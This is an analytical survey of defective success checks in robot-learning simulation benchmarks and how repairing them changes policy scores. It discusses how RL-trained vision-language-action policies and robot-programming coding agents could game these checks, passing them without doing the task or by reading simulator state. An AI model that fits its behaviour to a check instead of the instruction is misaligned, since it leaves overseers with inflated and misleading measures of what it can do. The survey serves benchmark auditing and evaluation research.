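Missing conditions caused 17 of the phantom successes, as in the bottle task, whose success check never tested for shaking. Another 10 came from loose geometric checks. In RoboCasa365, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it, and an upside-down mug under a coffee machine's spout counts as ready for coffee. Many of its tasks share the same few placement functions, so one loose tolerance affects all of them.

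Silent failures mostly came from requirements that the instruction didn't mention. For example, RoboDojo rejects a tile showing the digit 8 if the robot has turned it by 180°, although the digit looks the same upside down.

RoboTwin's most common fault leads its checks to accept failed attempts and reject successful ones. The checks treat the gripper as open when the last command sent to it is above 0.8, regardless of where the fingers are. The command changes at once but the fingers take time to move, so a check can accept an attempt while the robot is still holding the object. In one task, the cup stood on its coaster and the arm had moved away, but the check kept rejecting the attempt because the last command was 0.7.

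Poor timing was the main cause of only three of the 40 phantom successes. One was a stack of three blocks with an overhang that was acceptable for each pair but too large for the whole stack. It passed the check and was falling within 60 milliseconds. Early verdicts also contributed to ten RoboTwin defects in which the benchmark recorded a success while the object was still in the gripper. Song and colleagues let these ten episodes continue with the gripper commanded open, and the object ended in the right place every time. Because the benchmark stops before the object is released, it can't distinguish a policy that would finish the task moments later from one that would never let go, and it credits both.

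### What repair did to the scores

To measure how often policies benefit from these defects, Song and colleagues repaired the checks and applied the old and new versions to the same rollouts. The repaired checks measure the force the fingers apply to the object, test only what the instruction requires, and include the one-second holding period. They still accepted 1,233 expert episodes.

The table gives the results for all 50 RoboTwin tasks. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how many of the failures identified by the repaired check the original check had accepted.

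| Policy | Original success rate | Repaired success rate | Original successes that were false | Real failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.4% | 35% |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 31% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.8% | 11% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 10% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 8% |

The two strongest policies had the smallest share of false successes, yet the original checks counted about a third of their failures as successes. This is probably because good policies rarely fail in obvious ways, so near misses make up more of their failures. A check that seems adequate for a weak policy can therefore miss a large share of a strong policy's failures.

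The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Across the five policies, the repairs removed 175 successes. In 92 of them, the robot never touched the object it was supposed to press. These attempts passed because the simulator can report a contact point across an air gap of up to 2 cm. Another 50 didn't last, such as when a phone tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand. On the bell task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and $\pi_{0.5}$ lost all its successes, but LingBot-VA lost none.

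Success rates fell by up to 3.8 points on RoboCasa365 but rose by 0.9 to 9.1 points on RoboDojo, because its original checks had rejected successful attempts. Both ranges overstate the effect on the full benchmarks, since Song and colleagues tested only tasks in which they had already found a defect. The RoboDojo samples were also small, at 110 episodes per policy, so the largest rise amounts to ten episodes. The policies' rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

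### The mug that was still in the gripper

Evaluations on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of tabletop tasks with written instructions, can also credit tasks too early, because they normally stop at the first state that passes the success check. In one task, the robot must put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. The check requires each mug to touch its plate, with its centre higher than the plate's centre and less than 30 mm from it horizontally, but doesn't require the robot to let go.

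OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into actions, attempted this task 50 times, and LIBERO credited 47 of the rollouts. Mensah and Kress-Gazit replayed each of the 47 exactly up to the first accepted state, then let the policy continue for 20 more steps. Only 16 passed their one-second rule. In one of the rollouts that didn't pass, LIBERO recorded a success when a mug touched the plate, although the gripper was still holding it. The robot then lifted the mug again, by 26.5 mm.

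The other 31 rollouts were not necessarily failures. Mensah and Kress-Gazit say only that some of the verdicts were premature and that some of the rollouts may deserve to count as failures. A robot that lifts a mug again may put it down properly two seconds later. Running every episode to its time limit and checking the mugs after release would show which rollouts failed, but running them for one extra second can't.

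The same LIBERO predicate that accepted a mug in a gripper can also be too strict. Another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, passed in 45 of 50 episodes, and its five failures all missed the threshold by less than 4 mm. Both mugs were resting on their plates in all five, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit argue that the policy fulfilled the instruction.

### A score that rose from 0.4% to 53.2%

Some methods make a robot policy faster by approximating its computations, without further training. This shouldn't make the policy more capable, but on some tasks the faster versions scored higher than the original. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by plotting the paths of objects against the regions that the success checks accept. They extended the search to seven benchmarks, including LIBERO, RoboTwin and RoboCasa, and found 22 bugs and four design limitations.

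The largest change came from a bug outside the success check. LIBERO-PRO alters LIBERO's tasks to test whether policies have merely memorized them, but the program that loaded the altered tasks took each instruction from an old filename. Fixing this raised the original policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. In another altered task with the same bug, the policy was told to turn on the stove while the check required the stove to be off, so a policy that followed the instruction failed. The low score reflected the wrong instructions, and the increase doesn't mean that the check had been accepting failures.

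Nine of the 22 bugs were mismatches between instructions, demonstrations and checks. Six were faulty instructions or starting scenes, and seven made runs impossible to reproduce. One faulty scene created false successes in a RoboCasa task about moving drinkware, because the starting and destination counters could be the same object, so the task was complete before the robot moved. When Chen and colleagues replaced such scenes, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 20% to zero.

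Two of the design limitations involve checks that accept failed attempts. In a RoboTwin task, the robot has to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. One of the faster versions of the policy knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it, and the check counted a success when the bottle rolled into the accepted region. Chen and colleagues then required the gripper to have been above that region in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered it. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the rates of the three faster versions fell from 26–28% to 22%. In another benchmark, a robot had to take a drink from a fridge, and the check accepted a carton that the robot had dropped on the way out. Requiring controlled removal cut one fast version's success rate from 19% to 9% and the original's from 35% to 31%.

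The other two limitations concern the simulation. A hammer in RoboTwin weighed 1 gram, and raising its weight to a realistic 600 grams reduced the original policy's success rate from 79% to 27%. The original check may have judged the simulated scene correctly, but the task was much easier than the real one. The simulator also smoothed out jerky movements that a real robot would have carried out.

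### How the audited policies had learned

A rise in false positives isn't enough to establish that a policy is exploiting the check. On the bottle task, the faster policies had more false positives than the original, but nobody had trained them against the check. The approximations that made them faster also changed how the arm moved, and some of the new movements happened to pass the check without completing the task.

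The OpenVLA-OFT mug case wasn't exploitation either. OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and an instruction into robot actions. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training as two rounds of imitation, first on a large and varied set of demonstrations and then on about 50 for each task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) confirms that OpenVLA-OFT typically learns by matching recorded actions, so LIBERO's success check plays no part in its training. Song and colleagues tested released policies unchanged and didn't compare versions from before and after training on a check, so their counts can't show exploitation.

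A success check can still influence imitation learning when it filters the training data. Some of RoboCasa's demonstrations come from MimicGen, a program that adapts a few human demonstrations to thousands of new scenes. Wan and colleagues note that MimicGen keeps only the attempts that pass the task's success check. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with LIBERO's success signal to generate trajectories, then trains VLA models on them. If the reinforcement learning policy had learned to exploit the check, the VLA models could learn to do the same by imitation.

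### Training on the success signal itself

Two methods from 2025, RIPT-VLA (Tan and colleagues) and SimpleVLA-RL (Li, Zuo and colleagues), use the simulator's success check as the only reward. Both start with a VLA model trained on demonstrations, let it attempt tasks in simulation, and give a reward of 1 if the check accepts the episode and 0 otherwise. Tan and colleagues prefer this to a learned reward, which they say can easily lead to reward hacking. The simulator's check avoids the errors of a learned reward, but it can still reward a policy for a failed task.

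RIPT-VLA runs $K$ attempts from the same starting state and compares each reward $R_k$ with the average of the others:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} R_j.$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the check accepts five of eight attempts, each accepted attempt gets $1 - 4/7 \approx 0.43$. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets 1 and the other seven get about $-0.14$. So if all eight attempts failed but the check wrongly accepts one, training reinforces that one as strongly as possible. If the check accepts all eight or none, the method discards the group.

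SimpleVLA-RL discards such groups too. It also makes the policy's actions more random during training and removes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Li and colleagues introduced these changes to help the policy find new solutions, but the changes could also help it find errors in the success check.

SimpleVLA-RL raised OpenVLA-OFT's average reported success rate on LIBERO from 91.0% to 99.1%, and from 48.9% to 96.9% when the model started with one demonstration per task. Tan and colleagues report a rise from below 4% to 97%, also after a single demonstration. The benchmark's own check produced both the reward and the final score, so these figures can't show how many of the new successes were false or short-lived.

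In September 2026, Wan and colleagues wrote that training against a simulator's final success check teaches a policy to satisfy the check without doing the task. They cited a demonstration in language models solving reasoning problems, and said that nobody had yet shown the pattern in robot policies. At the time of their survey, there was also no count from before and after training that could rule it out.

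SimpleVLA-RL trained on several RoboTwin tasks that have faulty success checks. Its success rate rose from 42.2% to 60.9% at putting bottles in the bin and from 17.1% to 39.6% at placing a phone on its stand. The bottle check can accept a bottle that rolls off the table, and the phone check can accept a phone that is about to tip over. Using the repaired checks to score rollouts from before and after training would show how much of each gain was real.

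Some evidence suggests that much of the improvement was genuine. Li and colleagues also tested the policies on real robots, with 50 trials per task and no real-world training. Success at stacking bowls rose from 38% to 70%, and at pressing a bell from 30% to 60%. A policy that had learned only to hover above the simulated bell would probably have done worse on a real one. The checks also seem too strict for aimless movement to pass. When the model had no demonstrations of five RoboTwin tasks, its success rate was zero on all five before and after reinforcement learning.

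In a task that required moving a can next to a pot, every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, but after training the policy pushed it into place. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a discovery, since grasping and pushing earn the same reward. Pushing seems a legitimate shortcut when the instruction is to move the can, but if the instruction were to pick it up, pushing would be a phantom success, as when the robot knocked the bottle off the table.

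*eRLT* (2026) trains on four LIBERO tasks with a reward of −1 for every step before success and 0 for the successful step, which favours finishing early. On the two-mug task, such a reward would favour touching the plate with a mug still in the gripper over taking longer to position it carefully first.

Coding agents, which write programs to control robots, can fit a program to a success check without reinforcement learning. They run the program, examine what failed, revise the code and try again. In their survey of such programs, Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes, about a quarter of which involved a check that contradicted the instruction or added a condition to it. An agent that keeps revising its program until it passes may therefore produce one that fits the check rather than the instruction. Simulator checks can also use information that a robot's sensors can't provide,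 such as exact object positions. A program with access to those positions could pass by reading them instead of finding the objects with its cameras, and it would then fail on a real robot.
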